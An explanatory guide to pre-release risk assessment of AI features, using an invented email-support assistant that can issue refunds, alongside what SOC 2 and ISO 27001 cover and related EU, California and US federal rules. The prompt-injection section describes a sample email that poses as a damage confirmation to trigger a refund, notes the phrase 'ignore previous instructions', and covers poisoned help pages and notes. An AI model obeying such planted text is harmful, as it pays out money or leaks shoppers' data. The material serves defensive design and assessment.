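# Risk assessment of AI features before release, and what SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 certifications cover

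## AI features, release stages and what a security certificate says

A company does a pre-release risk assessment to decide whether an AI feature, meaning one built on a machine-learning model, is fit to offer to all its customers. Staff define what the feature includes, list what could go wrong and test for it. A control is any technical or organisational measure that reduces a risk, and the risk that remains once controls are in place is called residual risk. Staff then present the residual risk to a named person, who must accept or refuse it.

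Customers seldom see a supplier's risk assessment of an AI feature. They usually ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls, or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which confirms that the supplier manages information security by a recognised method. Accountants and standards bodies designed both with ordinary software in mind. A company can hold both even if users can get its AI model to pay refunds they aren't owed by wording their requests a certain way.

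### The parts of an AI feature

An AI feature is a part of a product whose behaviour depends on a machine-learning model, together with its prompts, data sources, tools and filters. The example assistant is an invented AI feature in a customer-support product that a software company sells to online shops. It reads incoming email, looks up account records, drafts replies and can issue refunds of up to $100. It handles 200,000 emails a month across all the shops.

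Suppose a shopper emails a shop to say that a lamp arrived broken. The product's code combines several pieces of text into one input for the model, a large language model. The input starts with the system prompt, which contains the software company's standing instructions, such as to refund damaged goods and never to discuss another shopper's account. The email comes next, followed by retrieved data, here the shopper's order history and the shop's page on breakages, both fetched from a database. The model writes a continuation of this text, which may be a draft reply or a request to use a tool. A tool is a function in ordinary code that acts outside the model, for instance by paying a refund. The code carries out the request and passes the result back to the model. Filters check the text going into and out of the model, and one might hold back any draft that contains a card number. The model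 runs on the servers of a supplier, which can retire a version and replace it on its own schedule.

A limit's reliability depends on which of these parts enforces it. In the example assistant, the refund tool's code caps each payment at $100, so no email can make it pay out $150 at once. The rule that refunds are for damaged goods is only in the system prompt, so it holds only when the model follows it, which is most of the time.

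A model-specific risk is one that comes from how a model behaves or how its developers trained it, as opposed to the servers, accounts and code around it. The main ones for a feature like this are:

- Indirect prompt injection: an attack in which text the model reads, such as an email or web page, contains instructions that the model then follows.
- Leakage through retrieval: the model passes on information that the code fetched for it to someone with no right to see it.
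- Data poisoning: an attacker plants material in the data a model learns from, or in documents it will later retrieve, in order to change its output.
- Fabricated output: the model states something false that has no basis in its input, such as a 90-day return period that the shop never offered.
- Unauthorised action: the model uses a tool where the company's rules forbid it, for example to refund a shopper who only asked about a delivery date.
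- Change of behaviour after a model update: the supplier swaps the version, and the same prompt and email now produce a different result, although the company changed no code.

These overlap, since an injected email may well lead to an unauthorised refund. The list could also include bias, which Baker Tilly, an accounting firm, treats as a separate category. In the example, bias might mean that shoppers who write fluent English get refunds more easily.

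### From internal test to general availability

Release stages have no standard names, and companies use terms such as alpha, beta, early access and preview in different ways. A feature usually goes through an internal test, then a preview, then general availability. In an internal test, employees try the feature on made-up data or their own data. In a preview, some customers use it under terms that typically promise little about reliability and let the company change or withdraw the feature. At general availability, the company offers it to all eligible customers under normal support and contract terms.

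Suppose the example assistant handled 4,000 emails a month for five shops during its preview, and a person approved every refund. If a failure happens once in 10,000 emails, there is about a two-in-three chance that nobody sees it in a month of preview. After general availability, with 200,000 emails a month, it happens about 20 times a month. A company might accept that if each failure is a mistaken refund, because the total cost is at most $2,000 a month, but probably not if each failure sends one shopper's address and order history to another.

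Once the product is on open sale, the kind of emails it handles changes as well as the number. The five preview shops volunteered, and an attacker had little reason to study a feature that so few people used. After release, an attacker can buy a subscription and practise attacks on the feature in private.

Supervision tends to fall at the same moment. The approval step is removed, because the feature was meant to save that labour, and the engineers who read drafts every morning during the preview move on to other work. Meanwhile, the company promises more, because its normal contract terms include commitments on confidentiality, availability and support. A shop may rearrange its staffing around those commitments, which makes the feature harder to withdraw later.

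### Assessment, attestation and certification

The company's own product managers, engineers, and security and privacy staff assess the feature, often with a lawyer. They base the assessment on the feature itself, including its design, data flows and test results. GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, reports that it has mapped the risks of its AI products in an impact assessment and in separate security and privacy reviews. It follows a standard that its parent company, Microsoft, wrote for AI systems. The weakness of such an assessment is that the seller is describing its own product, so an outsider has to trust it or ask for the test records. Still, it is the only one of the three kinds of assurance that is always about the feature itself.

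In an attestation, an independent practitioner examines claims that a company's management makes and writes an opinion on them for the people who rely on them. A SOC 2 report is an attestation report on a service provider's controls. Only a certified public accountant (CPA) may issue one, under the professional standards of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). There is no SOC 2 certificate, although people often speak of being "SOC 2 certified". Control Institute's *Attestation Standards* explains that the accountant gives an opinion on the controls in scope over a stated period and does not guarantee the absence of security problems.

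The accountant judges the controls against the AICPA's trust services criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report* (Hicks and Dettloff, 2025) notes that only security is compulsory, and that the company chooses which other categories to include and which of its services the report covers. For each criterion, the AICPA lists points of focus, which help to judge whether a company meets the criterion but are not requirements.

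A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date, that is, whether they would work if carried out as described. A Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period, typically six or 12 months according to Sensiba's *Key Elements of a SOC 2 Report*. Customers who ask for "a SOC 2" generally mean a Type 2 report. *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement on cybersecurity in health benefit plans, lists the contents of a Type 2 report. Management supplies a description of the system and a written assertion that the controls were suitably designed and worked. The auditor adds an opinion on both and describes each test and its result. For example, to test a rule that leavers lose their access within a day, an auditor might take a sample of leavers and compare the date each person left with the date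 their access was removed.

Because the report covers a past period, it can easily leave out a new feature. A shop that reads a report for calendar year 2026 learns nothing about an assistant the company first switched on in February 2027.

The quality of the work behind the opinion also varies. *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026) quotes CPAs who fear that technology vendors' offers of faster and cheaper reports are damaging the reputation of SOC services. The AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about one compliance vendor. Although the allegations concern a single firm, they are a reason to look at who signed a report.

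ISO/IEC 27001 certification covers an organisation's information security management system (ISMS), which consists of the policies, risk process and reviews it uses to look after its information. The organisation chooses which part of its business the system covers. IEC (2022), which publishes the standard jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes the requirements as generic and intended for organisations of any type or size. The organisation must assess and treat its own security risks, and it may not leave out any requirement in clauses 4 to 10. External certification bodies, not ISO, carry out the certification. They examine documents, interview staff and check records such as risk registers and internal audits. Accreditation bodies vouch for the certifiers' competence, within an international framework that Global ACI now runs.

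According to ISO, a conforming system gives outsiders confidence that the organisation manages its risks adequately by applying a risk management process. The organisation decides which risks to address and how, and the certifier checks that it has a working method for making those decisions. If the organisation's risk register omits prompt injection, an attentive auditor may ask why, but the standard includes no test of a model that would reveal the omission.

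For the example assistant, a careful reader could repeat the following sentences and not much more. The dates are invented.

| Document | What the reader may say |
| --- | --- |
| Feature assessment | "The company tested this version of the assistant for these risks, and its head of product accepted the residual risk on 3 March." |
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | "In an independent accountant's opinion, the controls in the system description had a suitable design on 30 June." |
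| SOC 2 Type 2 report | "In an independent accountant's opinion, those controls had a suitable design and operated effectively from 1 January to 30 June." |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | "A certification body found that the company's ISMS, within the scope on the certificate, meets the standard." |

The last three sentences have nothing to do with the assistant unless the company brought it into scope.

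### Whether a control operated and how the model behaves

Suppose the company did bring it into scope, and wrote a control requiring the security team to run 500 prompt-injection attempts against the assistant before each release and the head of product to sign the result. There were four releases in the year. The auditor asks for four test records and four signatures, finds them all, and rightly concludes that the control operated effectively. Now suppose that 40 of the 500 attempts succeeded in each test, and the head of product signed anyway. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, was 8%, so someone who sends the assistant 25 such emails can expect about two to work. The auditor's conclusion is still correct, because the control required only the test and the signature, whatever the success rate.

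The gap is narrower with ordinary software. The code behind the $100 cap treats every request the same way, so an auditor who sees it reject $150 once, and sees that nobody has changed the code since, can reasonably assume that it rejected $150 all year. The auditor can't make the same assumption about the sentence on damaged goods in the system prompt. An auditor can confirm that the sentence was there every day of the period and still not know how often the model failed to follow it, or what wording would cause it to fail.

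A SOC 2 report can provide some information about a model's behaviour, depending partly on how the company words its controls. If the control in the example also forbade any release with an attack success rate above 1%, the auditor would have to report four failures. The opinion would then include some information about the model, though only about its response to the 500 attacks the company chose. Baker Tilly recommends controls of roughly this sort: tests for accuracy, bias and error rates before deployment, a record of every model change, and monitoring afterwards. The company still does the testing and sets the pass mark, while the auditor checks that it followed its own procedure.

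Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* states more explicitly that SOC reports focus on IT controls and were not designed to independently validate an AI system's accuracy. Sensiba is an audit firm that sells a separate AI report, so it has an interest in the gap, but its description fits the example. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* likewise places prompt injection and unauthorised actions by AI agents outside the scope of existing certifications. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the AICPA has drafted new points of focus on prompt manipulation, data poisoning and model monitoring. If the AICPA adopts them, auditors will have a reason to ask what a company does about these risks, though companies will still answer by showing their controls.

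Some sellers already pay for additional certification that tests how their AI behaves. Fieldguide, which makes AI agents for audit and advisory firms, had a SOC 2 Type 2 report and a certificate under ISO 42001, the management-system standard for AI, when it added AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) describes a process that uses thousands of adversarial scenarios and retests the agents' behaviour at least every quarter. Bramwell (2026) reported in October, in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, that the AICPA had since partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents.

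Testing a model's behaviour doesn't answer questions about the supplier's controls, which an auditor can answer. An attack success rate of 1% in March describes one version of the model, with one system prompt, against one set of attacks. A buyer can't learn from it who can edit that prompt, whether an engineer who left in April can still log in, or whether anyone will run the test again when the supplier replaces the model in May.

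## Setting the boundary and depth of the assessment

Since test results hold only for the exact feature tested, the team first writes down what it is assessing. The boundary should include every component that can change what the model reads, writes or can do. For the example assistant, that includes the refund tool and the shops' help pages but not the product's billing system, which the company's ordinary security reviews cover. *Memo 25-21* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets a similar boundary for US federal agencies. It covers the functions that implement or rely on AI, not the whole information system around them.

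### The component inventory

The inventory lists those components in enough detail for a second person to tell later whether anything has changed. An engineer can take much of it from the code, because a request to the model's supplier typically names the model and lists the tools it may use. The rest comes from contracts and from asking colleagues. For the example assistant, with invented details, it might read:

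| Component | Example assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Model and version | A supplier's large language model, version dated 9 November 2026 |
| Host | The supplier's servers; the other parts run in the company's own cloud account |
| Prompts | The company's system prompt, plus up to 2,000 characters of instructions that each shop can add |
| Data read | Emails and attachments, names, addresses, order history with delivery notes, the shop's help pages |
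| Data written | Draft replies, refunds, notes on the shopper's account |
| Permissions | An employee's own access when an employee asks a question; otherwise a service account that can read every shop's records |
| Tools | Look up an account, save a draft, issue a refund of up to $100 |
| Logs and retention | The company keeps full inputs and outputs for 90 days, the supplier for 30 |
| Training on customer data | The supplier's contract forbids it; the company stores employees' edits to drafts and hopes to train on them later |
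| Human checks | A shop employee reads and sends each reply; nobody approves refunds |
| Intended uses | Questions about orders, and refunds for damaged goods |
| Foreseeable uses | Job applications and medical questions that reach the same inbox; false claims of damage |

The version needs a date because suppliers often also offer a model under a general name that always points to the newest version. If the code uses the general name, the supplier can change the feature at any time by releasing a new version.

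It helps to note who can write to each source of data. Anyone with an email address can write to the inbox. An attacker can also put instructions in the order history, which looks like the shop's own data but contains delivery notes that shoppers typed at the checkout.

The permissions entry is the worrying one. When an employee asks the assistant a question, the code can limit the assistant to what that employee may see. An incoming email has no logged-in user, so the code uses a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Here that account can read every shop's records, and only a filter in the code limits a lookup to the shop that received the email. Separate accounts for each shop would be safer.

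The law requires some companies to write part of this down. *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025) sets out the fixed list of details that California requires for certain uses of personal information. The list includes where the information comes from, roughly how many people it concerns, and which suppliers receive it and why. The business must also state the minimum information it needs. The example assistant, for instance, hardly needs five years of orders to deal with one broken lamp. But this is a privacy list with no separate entry for tools or the model version, so a company that completed nothing else could easily leave out the refund tool.

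Foreseeable uses can change a company's legal position. If a shop lets the assistant sort the job applications in its inbox, the assistant is being used for recruitment, which EU law treats as a high-risk use of AI. Under draft European Commission guidance, as described by the law firm Paul Weiss, providers of AI systems with many possible uses should exclude high-risk uses consistently in their technical documentation, marketing and contract terms, or the systems will fall under the heavier duties for high-risk AI. A contract clause excluding recruitment would therefore not be enough if the sales page promised an assistant that deals with everything in the inbox.

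### Screening and full assessment

Not every feature deserves this much work. A company can start with a short screening, a single page that the product manager fills in, with four questions:

- Does the feature act, for instance by sending, changing or paying something?
- Does it touch sensitive data, such as health details or records that one customer must not see about another?
- Does it read content that outsiders can write?
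- Can its output affect someone's rights, or their access to work, credit or a service?

If any of the four answers is yes, the feature gets a full assessment, which consists of a complete inventory, a rated list of risks, tests and a signed release decision. Otherwise, it gets a short record and the ordinary security review. For example, all four answers would be no for a button that suggests shorter titles for a shop's help pages, because it reads only what employees wrote and an employee accepts or rejects each title.

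For the example assistant, the answer to the first three questions is plainly yes. The fourth is arguable because a $40 refund matters much less than a mortgage, but a shopper with a broken lamp often has a legal claim to the money, and the assistant decides whether to pay it.

Full assessments can vary in length. For example, a feature that only summarises incoming emails for employees reads outsiders' content but can't make payments. The team should test whether an attacker's email can distort the summary, but it can skip payment tests as long as the feature has no tools.

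### Laws that require an assessment before release or use

A company sets its own tiers, but the law makes an assessment compulsory for some features. The oldest of the main duties is Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, particularly where the processing uses new technology. Three cases always count:

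- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them
- large-scale processing of specially protected data, such as health data, or of criminal records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places

In the assessment, the organisation has to describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the measures to address them. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, the organisation must consult its data protection authority before the processing starts.

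This duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For the example assistant, that is normally the shop. The software company handles the emails on the shop's behalf and must help with the assessment, in practice by supplying most of the inventory. If it trains a model on employees' edits for its own purposes, it probably becomes a controller too. In 2017 guidelines, European data protection authorities listed nine warning signs, including new technology and large scale, and advised that two are enough in most cases to require an assessment. A large shop should therefore expect to do one. It must do so before the first real email goes in, which means before it joins the preview, not just before general availability.

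The EU's AI Act imposes more detailed duties on fewer companies. Articles 9 and 15 apply to the provider of a high-risk AI system, broadly the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. According to the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must estimate these risks under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, add any that monitoring reveals after release, take measures against them, and judge the residual risk acceptable.

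The provider must test the system "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before it goes on the market, according to the text that the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces. It can't run 500 attacks, see 40 succeed and only then decide that an 8% attack success rate is acceptable. Article 15 adds duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against data poisoning and inputs designed to cause model errors. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but a provider would struggle to argue that the article doesn't cover it.

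None of this applies yet to high-risk systems. The duties for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The example assistant falls outside these duties as long as it handles only orders and refunds.

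California's rules apply to businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), broadly for-profit companies that operate in the state and are either above a certain size or trade heavily in personal data. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) counts six kinds of processing that require a risk assessment, including selling or sharing personal information, processing sensitive personal information, and using automated decision-making technology for a significant decision. A significant decision is one that provides or denies financial services, housing, education, work or health care. Using a generative model does not in itself require an assessment. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA)'s *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records that the agency removed references to artificial intelligence and generative models from the triggers it had proposed.

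The business must weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits, and the person who approves the assessment must have the authority to help decide whether to go ahead. A refund for a lamp is probably not a significant decision, but a shop that sells medical goods will receive health details in its inbox, so the assistant will process sensitive information. As the shop's service provider, the software company must supply the facts the shop needs for its assessment. The employment law firm Littler notes that a GDPR impact assessment contains much of the same information, and California lets a business reuse one if the business adds any missing information.

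The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and new processing needs an assessment before it begins. Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess processing that started before that date. They must send their first submissions to the agency by 1 April 2028, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Francis and Gluck liken these submissions to metadata, such as the number of assessments a business has done, so the agency won't learn much from them. It can require a business to provide the full report within 30 days, but even the full report may leave out the harms the business identified.

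The OMB memo requires US federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Before deployment, the agency must test the system and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who took no part in the development reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. Agencies had 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document that they follow these practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. Small, short pilots are exempt if that officer certifies them. The memo does not cover national security systems.

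The memo places no direct duty on companies that sell to agencies, but it will affect them. An agency that can't inspect a model must test it another way, either by querying the service or by giving the seller test data and collecting the results.

### Fixed questions and case-by-case judgement

California requires the same list of details from every business that has to do an assessment. Colorado's privacy rules, which Francis and Gluck compare with California's, let the company decide the level of detail but require it to consider the type, amount and sensitivity of the data. Companies designing their own process also choose between a fixed list and a level of detail that depends on the data.

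A fixed questionnaire makes two assessors more likely to reach the same answer and lets an auditor spot blanks, but it misses anything its author didn't think of. A form written for chatbots in 2023 may have no question about tools, so a team could fill it in honestly and never mention that the feature issues refunds. Judgement works better for new kinds of feature, but the person judging often wants the feature released.

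OMB's memo combines a definition of high-impact AI with a list of uses it presumes to be high-impact. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must say so in writing, and the agency then publishes a summary of the reasons, as far as the law allows. That looks like a good safeguard, but a lot still depends on how officials interpret "principal basis" in the definition.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that most AI in federal hiring, including AI that helps evaluate applicants, is not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasons that the output generally isn't a principal basis for the decision if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy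 & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this part of them. A tool that assesses and recommends candidates can strongly affect who gets the job, and under OPM's reading it may do so without the testing or impact assessment required for high-impact AI.

Other rules treat such a tool differently. Under the CCPA rules, a business is exempt from the provisions on automated decisions only if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. California's separate employment regulations apply if the tool influences the final choice, even when a person makes it. The EU puts employment on its high-risk list.

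In a company's own process, it is safer to use fixed questions to decide which features need a full assessment, and judgement to decide how much work follows. Anyone can move a feature up a tier, but moving it down should require a written reason from someone outside the product team. The questions should also cover what the output influences, because "Does a person approve it?" is too easy to answer with yes. If an employee approves refunds based on the model's one-line summaries of emails, the answer is truthfully yes even if the employee never reads the emails.

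### Missed connections and "minor" changes

A team can fill in every form and still assess the wrong thing. Suppose the company runs 1,000 sample emails through the model with the tools switched off, and reviewers find 990 of the drafts acceptable. The figure is correct, but it doesn't cover refunds, because the model couldn't issue any during the test. The test also can't show what happens when a shopper quotes someone else's order number and the lookup tool, which runs on the broad service account, returns a stranger's address. The supplier's own safety tests have the same limit, because the supplier tested the model without this company's tools or data.

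A later change can also invalidate a good assessment. Suppose that four months after release, an engineer adds a tool that lets the assistant change the delivery address on orders that haven't left the warehouse. This takes thirty lines of code and one more sentence in the system prompt, and the model stays the same, so the team treats the change as minor. But the $100 cap applies only to refunds, so it wouldn't stop someone from using an email to get the assistant to redirect a $900 camera.

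When an assistant that already takes actions gains a new tool, comparing the old and new inventories will reveal the change. Repeating the screening won't, because the answers will be the same as before. The assessor should always review a feature again when it gains a new tool, data source or permission, whatever other triggers the company sets when it decides on release.

The legal tests for a change also depend on its effect, not on how much code it took. OMB counts an update as a significant modification if it alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. In California, a business must update its assessment within 45 days of a change that creates new harms, makes known ones more likely or more serious, or weakens a safeguard. The EU's rule could be the most expensive to meet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a significant design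 change after the cut-off date triggers the full high-risk duties, including a formal conformity assessment. A company that sells a recruitment tool before December 2027 could therefore become subject to all of these duties through a single later redesign.

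## Identifying and rating the risks

To find out what could go wrong, the team follows data through the components listed in the inventory and asks at each step who wrote the data and what the model could do after reading it. Security engineers call this threat modelling. They developed it to anticipate attacks, but it also uncovers many mistakes.

### Following an email through the feature

A rough diagram on one page is enough. For the example assistant it has six steps:

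1. An email arrives in a shop's inbox.
2. The code looks up the sender's orders and fetches relevant help pages.
3. The code joins these to the system prompt and the shop's own instructions, and sends everything to the supplier's servers.
4. The model returns a draft reply or a request to use a tool.
5. If the model requested a tool, the code runs it and sends back the result, and step 4 repeats.
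6. An employee reads the draft and sends it.

The team marks each place where text from outsiders enters the system, here the emails, their attachments and the delivery notes in the order history. It also marks each place where the model can act or disclose something: the refund tool, the drafts, and the notes it writes on shoppers' accounts. Any route from outsiders' text to an action or a disclosure is a possible risk, and the team checks what, if anything, blocks it.

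An employee checks the model's replies before they are sent but doesn't check its refunds, and the code only limits each refund to $100. A single email that got the model to call the refund tool ten times could therefore cost the shop $1,000. The diagram may also show that the account lookup returns the model's earlier notes, in which case instructions that an attacker gets into a note can take effect months later.

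Next, the team asks what each party could gain or lose. A shopper could gain $100 and keep a working lamp. An employee could refund a friend and blame the assistant. A stranger might want a particular shopper's address. That shopper has the most to lose and may never have written to the assistant. An honest shopper can also lose out if the assistant wrongly rejects a claim, a risk the team will miss if it thinks only about attackers.

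The taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) works well as a set of prompts for thinking about attackers. It lists four goals: to stop a system working, to make it do the wrong thing, to obtain private information, and to get round restrictions on its output. It also distinguishes what an attacker controls, which may be the training data, the queries, the material the model reads, or the model itself. Shoppers control some of what the example assistant reads. Employees control queries, and will also control training data if the company starts training on their edits.

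Going through the combinations reveals less obvious attacks. For example, NIST describes injected instructions that forbid a model to use a certain tool. Such an instruction would do little harm in one email, but in a help page it could disable order lookups for every email that leads the code to fetch that page.

### How indirect prompt injection works

A shopper whose lamp arrived in perfect condition might email to ask for a receipt and add a line telling "the support system" that the warehouse has confirmed the damage and that it should now issue the refund. The code joins the email to the system prompt and sends both to the model as a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The model repeatedly predicts a likely next token and adds it to the sequence. Because the system prompt contains a rule to refund damaged goods and the email contains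 what looks like an official finding of damage, the model is fairly likely to request the refund tool. If it does, the code pays the refund.

A customer might get a refund as easily by lying about a broken lamp as by prompt injection, and shops already dealt with such lies before they used AI. Prompt injection is more serious when it gets something no customer could get by asking, such as ten refunds on one order or another shopper's address.

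Developers usually put markers around the email to separate it from the system prompt, and suppliers train models to give the system prompt priority. Both make attacks harder. But the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence. The priority is a tendency the model learned from examples, and no other part of the software enforces it.

Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into an input such as a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the input to the database separately from the command, so the database never treats it as one. The same fix isn't available for a language model, which has no separate input for the email.

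The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out its position in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues there that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can always, in principle, trick into misusing its privileges. On this view, prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and an organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the task.

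NIST compares the two kinds of injection because data and instructions share a channel in both. It doesn't suggest that the fix for one works for the other, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The January 2024 edition of its report, as Willison (2024) quotes it, found "no comprehensive or foolproof solution" for protecting models against adversarial prompts. The March 2025 edition reports that current models remain highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the model's own user. It recommends that developers design systems assuming that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output.

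Software can look for injected instructions, but this is only a partial defence. NIST warns that attackers can fool the detector too, and that it may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is weaker still because attackers can reword them in endless ways, as David C points out.

Limiting what a successful attack can do is more dependable. David C recommends that while a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A shopper can see their own orders and ask for a refund but can't grant one, so the example assistant shouldn't have the refund tool while it reads a shopper's email.

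The company could let the assistant propose refunds and have an employee approve them, but would lose much of the saving. Or it could knowingly break the rule and have the code check whatever it can: that the order exists, that it belongs to the account linked to the sender's address, and that nobody has already refunded it. An attacker might forge an address, but clever wording won't get past these checks because they don't depend on the model.

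### The risk register

The team records each risk in a register with its cause, its consequence, the control and an owner. Prompt injection deserves the attention it gets, but it accounts for only part of what the register should cover. In the example, with one risk of each kind, it might begin like this:

| Kind of risk | Cause | Consequence | Control | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security | An email contains instructions that the model follows | Repeated refunds on one order | Code allows one refund per order | Payments engineer |
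| Privacy | A shopper quotes someone else's order number | A stranger's address appears in a draft | Code limits lookups to the sender's own orders | Privacy lead |
| Wrong or fabricated output | No help page covers opened goods, so the model makes up a rule | The shop must honour the rule or upset the shopper | Add the page; an employee reads each draft | Product manager |
| Harmful content | A shopper asks whether to take a medicine after an allergic reaction | Dangerous advice | Code passes medical questions to an employee | Support manager |
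| Unequal treatment | The model accepts fluently written claims more readily | Valid claims fail because of the writer's English | Compare decisions on the same claim in different wording | Data scientist |
| Excessive permissions | One service account can read every shop's records | One faulty filter exposes all shops | A separate account for each shop | Infrastructure engineer |
| Supplier failure | The supplier has an outage or retires the model | Emails go unanswered | Emails return to the employees' queue | Operations manager |
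| Misuse | A shop uses the assistant to sort job applications | Unfair rejections, and duties under employment and AI law | Contract ban; code withholds such emails from the model | Company lawyer |

The cause of each risk should be specific enough for the owner to act on. An owner can quickly write a missing help page, but "the model may hallucinate" doesn't identify anything to fix. The owner also needs the authority to change the control. If the privacy lead owns the service account risk but only the infrastructure team can split the account, the risk will probably stay open.

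It is worth recording beside each control whether ordinary code enforces it or whether it depends on a model. For example, a filter depends on a model if it uses a second model to recognise medical questions.

### Published lists of risks

A team will miss risks if it works only from its own diagram, so it then compares the register with published lists. The best known come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation. OWASP (2026) describes its latest Top 10 for LLM Applications as the work of hundreds of AI security experts. Prompt injection is again first, and disclosure of sensitive information is second. The third risk is excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires.

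The entries further down are supply chain problems, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context such as the system prompt, weaknesses in the databases used for retrieval, and careless handling of the model's output. Unbounded consumption would be a useful addition to the example register, because an attacker could send 50,000 very long emails at almost no cost and the software company would pay the supplier to process them all.

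That list treats the model as a component of an application. OWASP has a separate list for agents, which are systems in which the model can use tools, keep a memory and carry out a series of steps. The agent list drew on more than 100 contributors, and its review board included people from NIST and the European Commission (OWASP, 2025). Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises all ten entries, which include abuse of an agent's identity and privileges, poisoning of its memory, and exploitation of people's trust in it. Misplaced trust is a risk for the employee who reads the drafts, because after 300 good ones in a week, that employee may well send the next one without reading it closely.

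The example assistant needs both lists because it can pay refunds. Neither list has an entry for unequal treatment, probably because security specialists wrote them.

MITRE ATLAS goes into more detail about attackers. MITRE, a US non-profit, modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, the May 2026 release has 16 tactics (an attacker's goals at each stage), about 101 techniques for achieving them, and 57 case studies. The stages help a team break an attack into steps. For example, an attacker might steal an employee's password, edit a help page and wait for the model to read it. The company could stop the attack at any of those steps.

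MITRE's *Updates* (2025) also introduced a maturity label for each ATLAS technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that a team has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it. The labels help with rating likelihood, but they don't show how often anyone will try the technique on a given product. ATLAS is also of little help with failures that involve no attacker, such as an AI feature inventing a return policy.

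A copy of a threat list such as MITRE ATLAS goes out of date quickly. ATLAS had 33 case studies in autumn 2025 and 57 the following May. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now publishes updates every month and has expanded its coverage of agents. The risk register should record which release the team used.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is broader and less specific about attacks. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the framework is voluntary and was released in January 2023, and its generative AI profile followed in July 2024. The framework's four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists the profile's 12 risks, which include confabulation (NIST's word for fabricated output), harmful bias, dangerous or hateful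 content, data privacy, and intellectual property. The harmful bias entry covers unequal treatment, which a team that began with the OWASP lists would be missing.

The profile is less useful on tools and permissions. NIST plans to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI agents, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still described the agent versions as proposed use cases in October 2026. The title follows a September executive order that told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

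NIST is also revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which now carries a notice that the White House has told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Whatever the revision drops, a company should keep false output and unequal treatment in its own risk register, because a shopper whose claim is wrongly refused can still complain and discrimination law still applies.

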